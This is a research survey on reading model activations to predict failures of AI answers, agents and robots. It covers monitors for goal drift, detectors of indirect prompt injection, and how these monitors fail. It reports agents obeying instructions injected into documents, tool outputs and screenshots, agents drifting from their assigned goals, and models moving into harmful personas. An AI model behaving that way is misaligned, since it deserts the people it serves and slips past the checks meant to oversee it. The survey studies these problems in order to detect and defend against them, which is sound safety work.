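If a model answers the same question several times and the answers agree, they are usually right. This check needs no access to activations, but it multiplies the compute required. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) sampled ten attempts at each of 1,000 questions from four factual benchmarks, then chose among them using a probe read after the reasoning and just before the answer. The probe's choices were about as accurate as a majority vote.

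A system that has already generated several answers gains little from an early probe. Kirin built a baseline that combined the question features with the agreement, length and confidence of four finished answers per question, and used it to decide which answers to trust. Adding the 48-token probe changed the error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage, by less than 0.001 on both the logic questions and school mathematics.

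The probe's score carries some information that agreement between answers doesn't. Among 1,855 logic answers that every other readable answer to the question supported, 36 were wrong, and the probe still tended to score the wrong answers lower than the right ones (AUROC 0.69). But a monitor of this quality would be of little use when errors are this rare. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would catch about 28% of the errors, and only one alarm in 19 would be correct.

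The early probe gives its score after 48 tokens of a single attempt, while the agreement baseline requires four complete answers of up to 448 tokens each. For a system deciding whether to continue an attempt, a weak forecast at that point can be more useful than a better one that arrives after all the answers are finished.

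## Can activations warn that an agent or robot is about to fail?

Activations can give some warning. A probe that reads them while an agent or robot works can often separate runs that will fail from runs that will succeed, sometimes within the first few steps. It is less certain that the warnings are usable on new tasks. The probe may only detect that a task is hard or a scene is familiar, and checking at every step creates many chances for a false alarm. Two studies report AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.99, but their probes scored between 0.69 and 0.91 on separately collected runs or under a different disturbance.

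These monitors are failure probes or anomaly detectors. None of the studies shows that the task signal weakens before a failure.

### When does a run fail?

An answer to a single question needs only one label. An agent's run yields an activation at every step, and somebody has to decide which steps should set off an alarm. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, count the last steps before a failure. If run $e$ fails at step $\tau_e$, the label at step $t$ is

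$$y_{e,t}=\mathbf 1\{0\le \tau_e-t\le K\}$$

With $K=15$, if a robot drops a bowl at step 200, steps 185 to 200 are labeled positive and earlier steps are labeled negative.

The time of failure is often debatable. Mahato and Ren's software sets it at the first wrong object, dropped object or stretch of 25 steps with almost no progress, or at the time limit if none of these occurs. Nobody checked these times by hand. In *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in general-purpose robot policies, annotators watched recordings and marked when they would have taken over. If the robot kept missing its grasp, they let it try a few times first, so the recorded time depends partly on how long they were willing to wait.

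Neighbouring steps also resemble each other, so a data set contains less information than its size suggests. Suppose 100 runs of 50 steps yield 5,000 activation scores, and any two scores from the same run correlate at 0.5. Their average is then only about as precise as the average of $5000/(1+49\times0.5)\approx196$ independent scores. A confidence interval that treats every step as independent will be far too narrow, so researchers should resample whole runs.

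A run's length can also reveal its outcome. In LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks for robots, a successful run stops when the task is done, while a failed one continues to the time limit. *SAFE* points out that a detector that only counted elapsed time would separate the two perfectly. To prevent this, it cuts every run of a task to the length of the shortest one when evaluating in LIBERO.

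Lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the failure. It means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that raised an alarm at the first step of every run would have the longest possible lead time.

### False alarms over a whole run

If a monitor has a false-alarm rate of $f$ at each step and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a successful run of $T$ steps is

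$$F_{\text{run}}=1-(1-f)^T$$

For $f=1\%$ and $T=50$, this gives the 40% mentioned earlier. Suppose 200 of 1,000 such runs fail and the monitor catches 160 of them. It also interrupts about 316 of the 800 successful runs, so only a third of the runs it flags are failing. To limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs, $f$ would have to be about 0.1%.

False alarms at different steps are rarely independent, but the rate per step doesn't show how much they overlap. With a 1% false-alarm rate at each of 50 steps, the share of successful runs affected could be anywhere from 1%, if the same runs set off the alarm every time, to 50%, if different runs do. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be measured on whole runs.

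Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor on this principle in *Doomed from the Start*. Each round of a run consists of the agent's action and the environment's response. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe computes a failure score from the activation at the last token of the action, and the system ends the run if the score exceeds that round's threshold. They searched for a combination of six thresholds that would let a chosen share of the successful runs pass every check. They tried four targets, from 90% to 97%, with three small language models in two text environments. In all 24 cases, the average share that passed was within one standard deviation of the target.

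Showing with 95% confidence that at least 98% of successful runs survive takes at least 149 successful runs in a fresh test, and showing it for 99% takes at least 299, however good the probe is. Even if all $n$ of those runs survive, the 95% lower confidence limit on the survival rate is only $0.05^{1/n}$.

### Goal-Drift Probes

*Goal-Drift Probes*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports the highest score for a language-model agent, an AUROC of 0.989 for predicting failure three steps ahead. The agent is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does household chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation, using a ReAct loop that alternates between written reasoning and actions. The failure probes far outperform a baseline that uses the agent's behaviour, as well as probes on randomly projected activations and on shuffled labels. Another set of probes identifies the agent's task with 83.4% balanced accuracy. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct,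 the same method predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

Only the paper's abstract appears to be public. It leaves out how the study determines when a failure occurs, which behaviour the baseline uses and how often the monitor would interrupt a successful run.

Step number is an obvious confounder. If most failures in ALFWorld are runs that hit the step limit, then "three steps before failure" is nearly always the same late step, and a probe could succeed by detecting how late it is. To control for this, the study fits a straight line that predicts the activations from the step number, subtracts the predictions and uses what is left. The AUROC stays at 0.939 or higher in every layer, so a linear relationship between activations and step number can't explain the result. But the subtraction removes only linear effects, so an activation that stays flat for most of a run and jumps near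 the limit would still carry some timing information.

On runs gathered separately with new random seeds, the AUROC falls to between 0.88 and 0.91, and on about 970 runs from another part of ALFWorld it is 0.88 to 0.90. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% per step would catch 82% of the failures at an AUROC of 0.989 but only about 25% to 33% at 0.88 to 0.91. The probes kept an average AUROC of 0.99 on types of chore they had not been trained on, so the drop on new collections suggests that the top score depends partly on some peculiarity of the original collection.

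The paper also claims that different kinds of failure share a single "about-to-fail" direction. It computed one direction for each kind, and every pair had a cosine similarity of at least 0.79, which is an angle of at most 38 degrees. To see what this implies, suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part $c$ and a part $e_i$ specific to that kind of failure, with the specific parts at right angles to $c$ and to each other and all of length $\lVert e\rVert$. Then

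$$\cos(d_i,d_j)=\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert e\rVert^2}$$

A cosine of 0.79 means the shared part accounts for 79% of the squared length. But anything that failed runs have in common, such as a long and repetitive transcript, would contribute to $c$. The shared direction is a real statistical pattern, but this doesn't show that it represents impending failure, let alone a lost goal.

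### Hard tasks, stuck runs and lost goals

An agent could fail because the task is too hard for it, because it is stuck in a loop, or because it has lost track of its goal. A probe could use any of these to predict failure, but only the last involves the task signal.

As with single answers, a predictor can score well from task difficulty alone. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gives the example of an agent that solved one software task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that knows only the two failure rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over these 20 runs.

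The study then tested activation probes on two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had each made ten attempts at each of 500 software tasks. The probes read activations after one, three, five and ten turns. Early monitors of every kind, including these probes, had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 at separating failed from successful attempts at the same task. For Laguna, the test could reliably detect only AUROCs above about 0.55, so a faint early signal may exist.

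Signs of failure can emerge later in a run. On about 80,000 runs by Llama 3 agents, a predictor based on visible behaviour scored 0.52 after two turns and 0.65 after 20, comparing runs of the same task. Selection may explain some of this increase, because fewer than half the runs lasted 20 turns. The same kind of predictor stayed at chance through turn 20 on 67,000 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B.

Ruan and colleagues found stronger early signals, but they compared runs across tasks. In TextCraft, a crafting game, their probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round for Qwen-2.5-7B. They fitted and tested it on different tasks, so it can't have memorised which tasks the agent fails, but it could still have learned what hard tasks have in common. The agents attempted each TextCraft task eight times, which is enough to compare runs within a task, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.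 Its ALFWorld result, an AUROC of 0.815, is a useful check on *Goal-Drift Probes* because the model family, size and environment are the same. However, Ruan and colleagues were predicting the eventual outcome from the early rounds, which is harder than predicting a failure three steps away.

In one of their results, for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. The request hadn't changed, so the probe was probably using something that had happened during the run, perhaps signs that the agent was stuck or search results that revealed how hard the request was.

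Ruan and colleagues also tested whether visible behaviour could predict failure as well as activations. Their baseline used the agent's confidence in its tokens, the length of its output and context, and the number of earlier error messages. With a target of losing 5% of successful runs, the WebShop monitor saved 42% of generated tokens using activations and 10% using behaviour alone. Adding the behavioural features to the activation probe did not improve it. A richer reading of the transcript than these simple measures provide might close part of the gap.

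Whether agents fail because they lose track of their goal remains untested. An agent that searches every cupboard for a mug until time runs out, for example, may still represent its goal well. *Goal-Drift Probes* could test for goal loss, because it can decode both the agent's task and its coming failure. If the agent were losing its goal, the task decoder's confidence should fall before the failure, and controlling for that confidence should make the failure probe much less accurate. The abstract doesn't report either result.

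### OpenVLA with a blocked view

Mahato and Ren's study of OpenVLA shows how a probe can score very well without predicting anything new. They ran the robot on five LIBERO tasks, 20 times each, and recorded one activation per step. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced the robot's successes from 57 to 17 out of 100. They fitted a logistic probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

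At layer 16, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972 on the failed runs. A baseline that measured how much the robot's actions varied when the image shifted slightly had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance. The area under the probe's precision-recall curve was only 0.352, so about one alarm in three, averaged over all hit rates, fell in the window before failure. That is still far better than random, because at most 16 of the several hundred steps in each failed run count as positive.

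The 0.972 measures how well the probe separates failed runs from successful ones after the fact. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested the probe on separate runs, but both sets used the same tasks, stored starting positions and random seed. The seed also determined how the image was altered, so the robot saw the same objects in the same places behind the same rectangle. The probe could succeed by recognising a scene in which an earlier run had failed. Keeping each run entirely in one set doesn't prevent this when another run recreates the same episode. Testing prediction would require new starting positions and seeds.

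The main score compares late steps with earlier steps in runs that all failed, so it doesn't show whether the probe can distinguish a failing run from a successful one. A probe that only detected how far the task had progressed might also score well. The labels were also slightly inconsistent, because training used a window of 20 steps and evaluation used 15.

The probe's AUROC fell to 0.689 when it was tested, without refitting, on images that shook instead of being partly covered. Under the usual assumption that scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate per step would catch about 28% of the steps before failure, compared with 92% under the original disturbance. This test still used the same tasks, starting positions and seed. A third disturbance, a change of colour, caused no failures, so it couldn't be used to test the probe.

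Mahato and Ren then set the alarm threshold so that 95% of steps in undisturbed runs fell below it. A warning required two consecutive steps above the threshold, lasted three steps and was followed by a pause of five. The monitor still gave an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run, although warnings were active during only 2.63% of steps. These figures imply runs of about 380 steps, so even a low rate per step produces several warnings. If warnings occurred at random, only about 4% of runs would have none. Some warnings may have been correct, since 43 of the 100 undisturbed runs in the main experiment failed, but one or two correct warnings per failed run would account for only a minority of the total. The threshold came from these same runs, so new runs could have more warnings.

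Lead time can be a misleading measure because a less accurate monitor can score better on it. In runs with the view blocked, the logistic probe had a lead time of 182 steps and gave ten warnings per run. A simpler monitor at the same layer, which projected activations onto the difference between average failed and successful runs, had a lead time of 375 steps but a much lower AUROC (0.61 against 0.82). Both lead times are far outside the 15-step window, so warnings that early were false alarms by the study's own labels.

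### Tests on unseen tasks

*SAFE* evaluates its detector on tasks not used to train it, which is a harder test than Mahato and Ren's. It trains small neural networks on a robot policy's last-layer activations, using only the final outcome of each run as the label. One version, SAFE-MLP, gives each step a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores over the run. The table gives SAFE-MLP's AUROC for OpenVLA and for versions of π0, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence.

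| Policy and setting | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Reproduction of π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| π0-FAST, real robot arm | 0.87 | 0.64 |

The detector's average AUROC on unseen tasks in simulation is 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best baseline, which measures how close the current activation is to those from earlier failures and successes. These averages may partly reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. The real-robot test has 30 successes and 30 failures for each of its 13 tasks, so a score that depended only on the task would have an AUROC of 0.5. The detector's 0.64 on unseen tasks in that test is therefore the better estimate of how well it recognises a failing run. It corresponds to catching about 22% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

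To set its threshold, *SAFE* uses functional conformal prediction, which controls false alarms over the whole run. From successful runs the method estimates the average score $\mu_t$ and a typical spread $w_t$ at each step. For each of $n$ other successful runs, it records the largest value of $(s_t-\mu_t)/w_t$, where $s_t$ is the failure score. It sorts these maxima and takes the one at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as a multiplier $q$. The threshold is then

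$$\delta_t=\mu_t+q\,w_t$$

With 99 runs and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold $q$ is the 95th smallest maximum. If a new successful run comes from the same source, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that it ever crosses $q$ is at most 5%. This bound holds even if steps within a run are correlated, because the method counts each run once.

The guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate doesn't apply to data from a new source. *SAFE* calibrated its thresholds on seen tasks and applied them to unseen ones, and the false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen level in three of the five settings.

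SAFE's warnings often came before the time that human annotators had marked. For π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of the failures right after the first time step, when the robot had hardly moved, so the detector must be relying mainly on the task and the starting scene. Such a forecast may be correct and useful, but it isn't evidence that the attempt has started to go wrong.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also uses its probes to classify the type of failure. On a real robot, three versions were right 54% to 57% of the time on seen tasks but only 13% to 22% on unseen ones, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. On a new task, an operator might therefore learn that something is wrong but not what to fix.

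### Detecting failures without examples of failure

Robot failures are expensive to collect and too varied to list. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains detectors only on successful behaviour and treats departures from it as warnings. Its method, FAIL-Detect, worked best with a network that learns to transform observations from successful runs into normally distributed noise. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce a vector longer than is typical of such noise, so the vector's squared length serves as the failure score. FAIL-Detect sets its warning threshold with the same conformal method as *SAFE*.

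FAIL-Detect uses encoded camera images, robot positions and planned actions, so it is more a comparison for activation monitors than an example of one. Its average balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Xu and colleagues took the best of several scores in each setting. They also can't be compared directly with an AUROC, because balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged at a single threshold.

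This approach is weakest in unfamiliar conditions, because it can flag a robot that is going to succeed. When Xu and colleagues started the towel-folding task with a crumpled towel, or gave the robot a green towel to clean up a spill, thresholds from ordinary runs sometimes flagged nearly every successful run. Recalibrating on successful runs in the new conditions helped, but an operator has no such runs when the conditions first change.

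Combining detectors also has a drawback, because it can increase false alarms. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses one score that responds to erratic movement and another that can rise earlier, and it raises an alarm when either crosses its threshold. The combination performed well on nearly all six real-world tasks, while each score alone did so only on some. But if each score wrongly flags 5% of successful runs, the pair will wrongly flag between 5% and 10% of them.

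### Goal drift in behavioural studies

The failures in these studies are mostly dropped objects, missed grasps and unfinished chores. Research on goal drift concerns a different kind of failure and has made almost no use of activations.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. They gave agents a goal in the system prompt, then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Their *Technical Report* (2025) distinguishes drift through action, such as buying the wrong shares, from drift through inaction, such as failing to sell them. For that report, they also asked the agents to state their goal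 at the end and used a language model to classify the replies.

*Inherited Goal Drift* uses the same trading simulation and computes drift at each step from the agent's holdings:

$$GD_t=\frac12-\frac12\cdot\frac{B_{\text{system}}-B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $B_{\text{system}}$ is the money in shares that serve the assigned goal, $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the money in shares that work against it, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. If an agent has invested everything, with 60% in the wrong shares, its drift is 0.6. In a second simulation, of a hospital emergency queue, drift is the fraction of patient pairs in the wrong order. Most of the newer models hardly drifted over 30 trading steps, but several kept drifting when they continued a transcript from a weaker agent that had already drifted.

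Neither team measured activations. Their scores show how far an agent's behaviour has departed from the goal, but not whether its task signal weakened beforehand.

Other researchers use "goal drift" differently. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it means that a temporary subgoal takes over, as when an agent keeps searching for information it already has. Mahato and Ren's software records any stall in the robot's progress as "goal_drift", even though a stalled robot may still represent the right goal. Despite the paper's title, the probes in *Goal-Drift Probes* predict whether a run will fail.

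Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, divides goal drift into two kinds. In commitment drift the agent abandons its plan, and in binding drift it keeps the plan but applies it to the wrong object. Arjmandi built an agent for puzzle games that stores its plan in ordinary code outside the language model. Without this store, the rate of commitment drift rose from 0 to 1, while the rate of binding drift stayed at 0. The evidence is thin, because the comparison comes from one game, only two of the three runs without the store gave a score, and the agent never completed a level in 52 runs. If the distinction holds, a monitor that looks for a weak task signal might catch commitment drift but miss binding drift, since an agent working on the wrong object could still have a strong signal.

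*Inherited Goal Drift* describes another case that a task decoder might miss. Its agents had to pursue low emissions first and then switch to profit. When they took over from a weaker agent that hadn't switched properly, most recognised that profit was now the goal and invested new money accordingly, but they failed to sell the environmental shares they already held. Their behaviour had drifted even though they stated the correct goal. An experiment with an open model could show whether the internal goal was also correct by recording the task signal at every step alongside $GD_t$.

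## Can activations show that a model has left its assigned task?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to translate a hotel review that contains an instruction to write a poem about the sea instead. If the assistant writes a good poem, it has failed, but its activations may show no sign of error, because the poem is easy to write, the model assigns high probability to its words, and the run isn't stuck. Srivastava and Aqlan's success probe had the same problem with robots that completed the wrong goal.

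A monitor for off-task behaviour has to look for a change of task. Most of the research concerns indirect prompt injection, in which outsiders place instructions in documents, web pages or tool outputs. These instructions differ from the competing readings of an ambiguous prompt because they come from text the model was only supposed to process, and from goal drift because they can take over at once rather than over many steps. Probes usually detect that a model has read an injected instruction, but the model leaves its task only if it obeys, and probes predict that less reliably.

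### Activations before and after reading

TaskTracker, the method of Abdelnabi and colleagues, gives a linear probe the change in the last token's activation $h$ when the outside text is added to the user's request:

$$\Delta=h(\text{request and text})-h(\text{request})$$

Unlike a task decoder, the method needs no list of possible tasks, because each case supplies its own baseline. Abdelnabi and colleagues also wrapped the input in a prompt asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, and read the activations before it replied. In a preliminary test on one model, the probe did as well without this wrapper.

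Their data set has more than 500,000 examples, each pairing a question or a general language task with a paragraph of text. In some examples, the paragraph contains an extra instruction at the beginning, middle or end. The probe on the best layer had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for all six models, which have 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

The hardest case for a monitor of the task signal is an inserted task of the same type as the user's. When the user and the inserted text both asked for a translation, but into different languages, the probe on Phi-3 3.8B reached 0.999, although its training data had included translation tasks. It also reached 0.999 when the inserted question was about the same paragraph as the user's. (The paper prints identical scores for these two tests at all five layers, so one set may be a copying error.) A signal for "translate" should stay strong whichever language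 the model translates into, so the probe is probably detecting an additional instruction, and the signal for the user's task may not have faded at all.

In another test, the same questions appeared in clean and altered paragraphs. In the clean ones, the question was a natural part of the text, as when a writer asks what the capital of France is and then answers. Probes on two early layers scored 0.62 and 0.58, while probes on three later layers scored 0.989 to 0.997. The later layers evidently distinguish a question that is just part of the text from one that asks the model to do something.

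The probe did less well on a private collection with longer documents, more languages and subtler wording. For Phi-3 14B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 on the main test to 0.934. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the false-alarm rate of a monitor that catches 80% of inserted instructions would rise from about 0.2% to 10%. Retraining on similar data raised the AUROC to 0.989.

Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the activations capture, which could be the meaning of the tasks or structural features such as where instructions occur. One result suggests that the signal depends on how the model interprets the text. They asked a model to summarise chat logs full of instructions, and told it with increasing firmness to ignore those instructions. A learned measure of the distance between the two activations fell from 1.15 to 0.54, about the same as for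 text without any instructions. However, the distances were similar for inserted instructions that a model had carried out and ones it hadn't. TaskTracker therefore detects an instruction from the wrong source, whether or not the model leaves its task.

### Attention to the original instruction

Attention Tracker comes closer to measuring a loss of the assigned task, because its score is based on how strongly selected attention heads attend to the user's instruction. To select the heads, Hung and colleagues compared 30 random sentences with the same sentences with an injected command added. They kept a head if its average attention to the instruction on the clean sentences, minus four standard deviations, was higher than its average on the altered sentences plus four standard deviations. The score improved AUROC by up to 10% over earlier detectors on two collections of short inputs.

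Hung and colleagues also compared several kinds of injection and found that the more successful kinds drew more attention away from the instruction. This fits the idea that a model leaves its task when the task signal weakens, but they compared only averages, not single cases.

The score can fail in agents. Kawasaki and Lee tested it on about 50 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks with simulated tools. For most model families, detection was close to chance, which they attribute to long, structured tool outputs. Length alone can distort the score. If a head spread its attention evenly over a 20-token instruction and an 80-token document, the instruction's share would be 20%. If a 1,980-token tool output replaced the document, the share would fall to 1%, even if nobody had tampered with anything. Kawasaki and Lee improved detection on other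 agent benchmarks by giving each head a learned weight, but this required training data from the setting where the monitor would be used.

### A banner of gibberish

A probe with a nearly perfect AUROC may still be detecting something incidental. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) show this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots, using recorded web browsing sessions. They drew a banner with a malicious instruction on some screenshots and trained a linear probe that separated these from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner with each of three others of the same size, position and colour, and scored the resulting screenshots with the same probe.

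| Banner | AUROC against ordinary screenshots | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe gave gibberish the same high scores as the malicious instruction, so its 0.998 result shows mainly that it can detect a banner with text on it. It may also be somewhat sensitive to content, since it tended to score harmless instructions lower than malicious ones.

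Li and colleagues also hid instructions in the text that accompanies a web page and in tool outputs. The probe scored only 0.71 and 0.77, while a classifier using four facts about the prompt scored 1.000. One of those facts was how much longer the prompt was than its own clean version, which is zero for every clean prompt. The test's design therefore guaranteed the perfect score, and a deployed monitor would have no clean version for comparison. In a more informative test, which used harmless text of roughly the same length, the probe tended to score the harmless text higher than the malicious text (AUROC 0.36 for both hiding places).

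The study is small, with one model, 20 test sessions and only five harmless instructions. The 95% interval for the scrambled banner runs from 0.33 to 0.65. The gibberish also kept the punctuation and capitals of the original. The study shows that this probe's AUROC was misleading, but other probes need their own controls.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) reply in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* that the trouble lies partly in small training sets. They trained linear probes on AgentDojo runs by eight open models, ranging from 2 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi-K3), to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on environments, system prompts and kinds of injection that were all absent from training. These figures are slightly optimistic because the team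 chose each model's best layer on the same test data. With few training examples, the probes scored much higher on the training set than on the new cases, and the gap narrowed as the team added data.

A narrow gap rules out shortcuts that work only on the training data, but not those that work everywhere, such as detecting text addressed to the reader, which injected tool results tend to contain. Testing for that kind of shortcut requires harmless insertions like those of Li and colleagues. TaskTracker partly controls for it by testing naturally phrased questions, and its later layers passed that test.

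### Exposure and compliance

A detector that identifies injected instructions perfectly can still be poor at detecting off-task behaviour. It raises an alarm whenever the agent reads an injected instruction, so its precision at this second task is the rate at which the agent follows those instructions. In Dong and colleagues' data, that rate was 24.1% for Qwen3-8B and 0.4% for GLM-5.2, so only one GLM-5.2 alarm in 250 would mean that the agent had carried out the injected task.

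The rates also show that a model can represent an injection without resisting it. The exposure probe scored higher on Qwen3-8B (0.976) than on GLM-5.2 (0.949), although Qwen3-8B followed injected instructions far more often. Dong and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge 634 steps at which the probe had correctly detected an injection in Qwen3-8B's input. In 31% of these steps, the agent's written reasoning didn't mention the risk. In another 47%, the reasoning identified the risk but the agent didn't act on it.

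Dong and colleagues also trained the Qwen3-8B probe to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed. Its AUROC was 0.825 to 0.891 on the held-out sets, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for exposure. The lower score is unsurprising because success depends on what the agent does over several later steps.

*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates detecting an injected instruction from predicting whether the model will follow it, for single responses. For each attention head, the paper computes the share of attention that goes to the developer's instruction as opposed to the data. It trains one probe to detect an injected instruction and a second, using only injected inputs, to predict whether the model will follow it. Both probes use measurements taken before the model writes its first token, so the second gives advance warning.

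Across six models and four tasks, the first probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000. When Qin and colleagues used its score to predict compliance, the AUROC was only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the second probe. The two probes used largely different heads. In Qwen3-8B, the first used about ten per task, while the second typically used 100 to 300. Some of those 100 to 300 heads attended less to the developer's instruction when the model was about to disobey it, but about as many attended more, so averaging attention to the instruction would miss much of the evidence.

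The difference matters most when a model usually resists injected instructions. The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B classifying the sentiment of 500 texts, each with an injected instruction, under four versions of the developer's prompt. An alarm is true if the model obeys the instruction in that text. The combined monitor raises an alarm only if both probes do.

| Developer's prompt | Instructions obeyed | Precision, first probe alone | Precision, both probes | Obeyed cases caught by both |
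|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 178 | 36% | 81% | 96% |
| Separate roles | 265 | 53% | 92% | 93% |
| Data between delimiters | 43 | 9% | 45% | 79% |
| Cues for the output | 50 | 10% | 61% | 88% |

Like the first probe, Attention Tracker flagged every resisted case. With two stronger prompts, the model resisted all 500 instructions, so every alarm from either detector was unnecessary. The combined monitor raised at most one alarm.

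The second probe could succeed by recognising which styles of injection tend to work, though not just by detecting inserted text, because all of its training cases contain some. Qin and colleagues trained the first probe on one style and tested it on others, but they report no such test for the second. Its performance also varied with the task. In translation, where the model is supposed to reproduce the text, the combined monitor wrongly stopped an average of 31% of the cases in which the model had resisted the injection.

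Compliance is also visible in an agent's actions. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trained a small network to read the log of a finished run and label each step as normal, the point of injection, hijacked, or a resisted injection. Without access to activations, the network flagged none of 218 runs with a resisted injection and found the exact point of injection in 98.7% of the hijacked runs. But the runs are synthetic, and a lookup of the people and companies in them predicts hijacking with 86% accuracy. The network also needs a finished log, which is too late for a warning, whereas Qin and colleagues' second probe predicts compliance before the response begins.

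### Movement along the Assistant Axis

A model can also leave its usual role without any injected instruction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using a continuous measure. They had each model answer questions in 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and also as its ordinary self. Like a task direction, the axis is the difference between two average activations,

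$$v=\mu_{\text{Assistant}}-\mu_{\text{roles}}$$

and the projection of a reply's average activation on $v$ tells how close the model is to its default persona.

Lu and colleagues then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message predicted much of the next reply's position ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) but little of the change from the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). The projection therefore responds mainly to what the user has just said, and a low reading may disappear when the subject changes.

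They created 2,750 opening turns in which the model played some role and answered an innocuous question. They then followed each opening turn with 440 harmful requests, one at a time, and recorded how often the model complied. The farther the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the reply to the harmful request was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The projection therefore accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful replies between opening turns. A high projection is reassuring because first replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. A low projection is ambiguous, since "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant but lead to different rates of harm.

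The role instruction remained in the conversation during the second turn, so it could have caused both the low projection and the harmful reply. Someone who read the prompt might have predicted the harm equally well, but Lu and colleagues don't report that comparison. A model can also change persona without leaving its task. If it plays a pirate because the user asked it to, it has moved along the axis while doing what it was told.

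There is better evidence that the direction influences behaviour. Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the projection and raised any projection that fell below it, in several layers at once. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful persona, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They chose the layers and the minimum from many combinations using the same prompts and tests, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

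## Can the score be read as a probability of failure, and does it hold when conditions change?

An operator can often read a probe's score as a probability of failure if the new cases resemble those the probe was trained on. With new kinds of questions, much longer inputs or an updated model, the probability can be badly wrong even when the score still ranks cases well.

### Calibration and ranking

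A score is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the runs given a 30% chance of failure actually fail. AUROC can't test this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every probability from a calibrated monitor would make the probabilities too low without changing the AUROC. Conversely, a monitor that gave every run the base rate of failure would be calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5.

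Most measures of task-signal strength are not probabilities. A head's output might have a length of 12, for example, which does not correspond to any particular chance of failure. A task decoder does output a probability, but 90% confidence that a robot is moving the bowl does not imply a 10% chance that the robot will drop it. Getting a probability of failure from any of these measures requires fitting the measure to recorded outcomes.

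A reliability diagram shows whether the fit worked. It sorts cases into bins by predicted probability and plots the average prediction in each bin against the observed frequency of the outcome. The points of a calibrated score lie on the diagonal. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, drew such a diagram for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model that forecasts news events. They compared the model's stated confidence with a probe that read its activations late in its reasoning. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76 for predicting whether a forecast would prove right. The probe's points stayed close to the diagonal, but forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right only 70% of the time, and those at 75% only 44% of the time.

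### The Brier score and expected calibration error

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose a run's true chance of failure is $q$ and the monitor gives $p$. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

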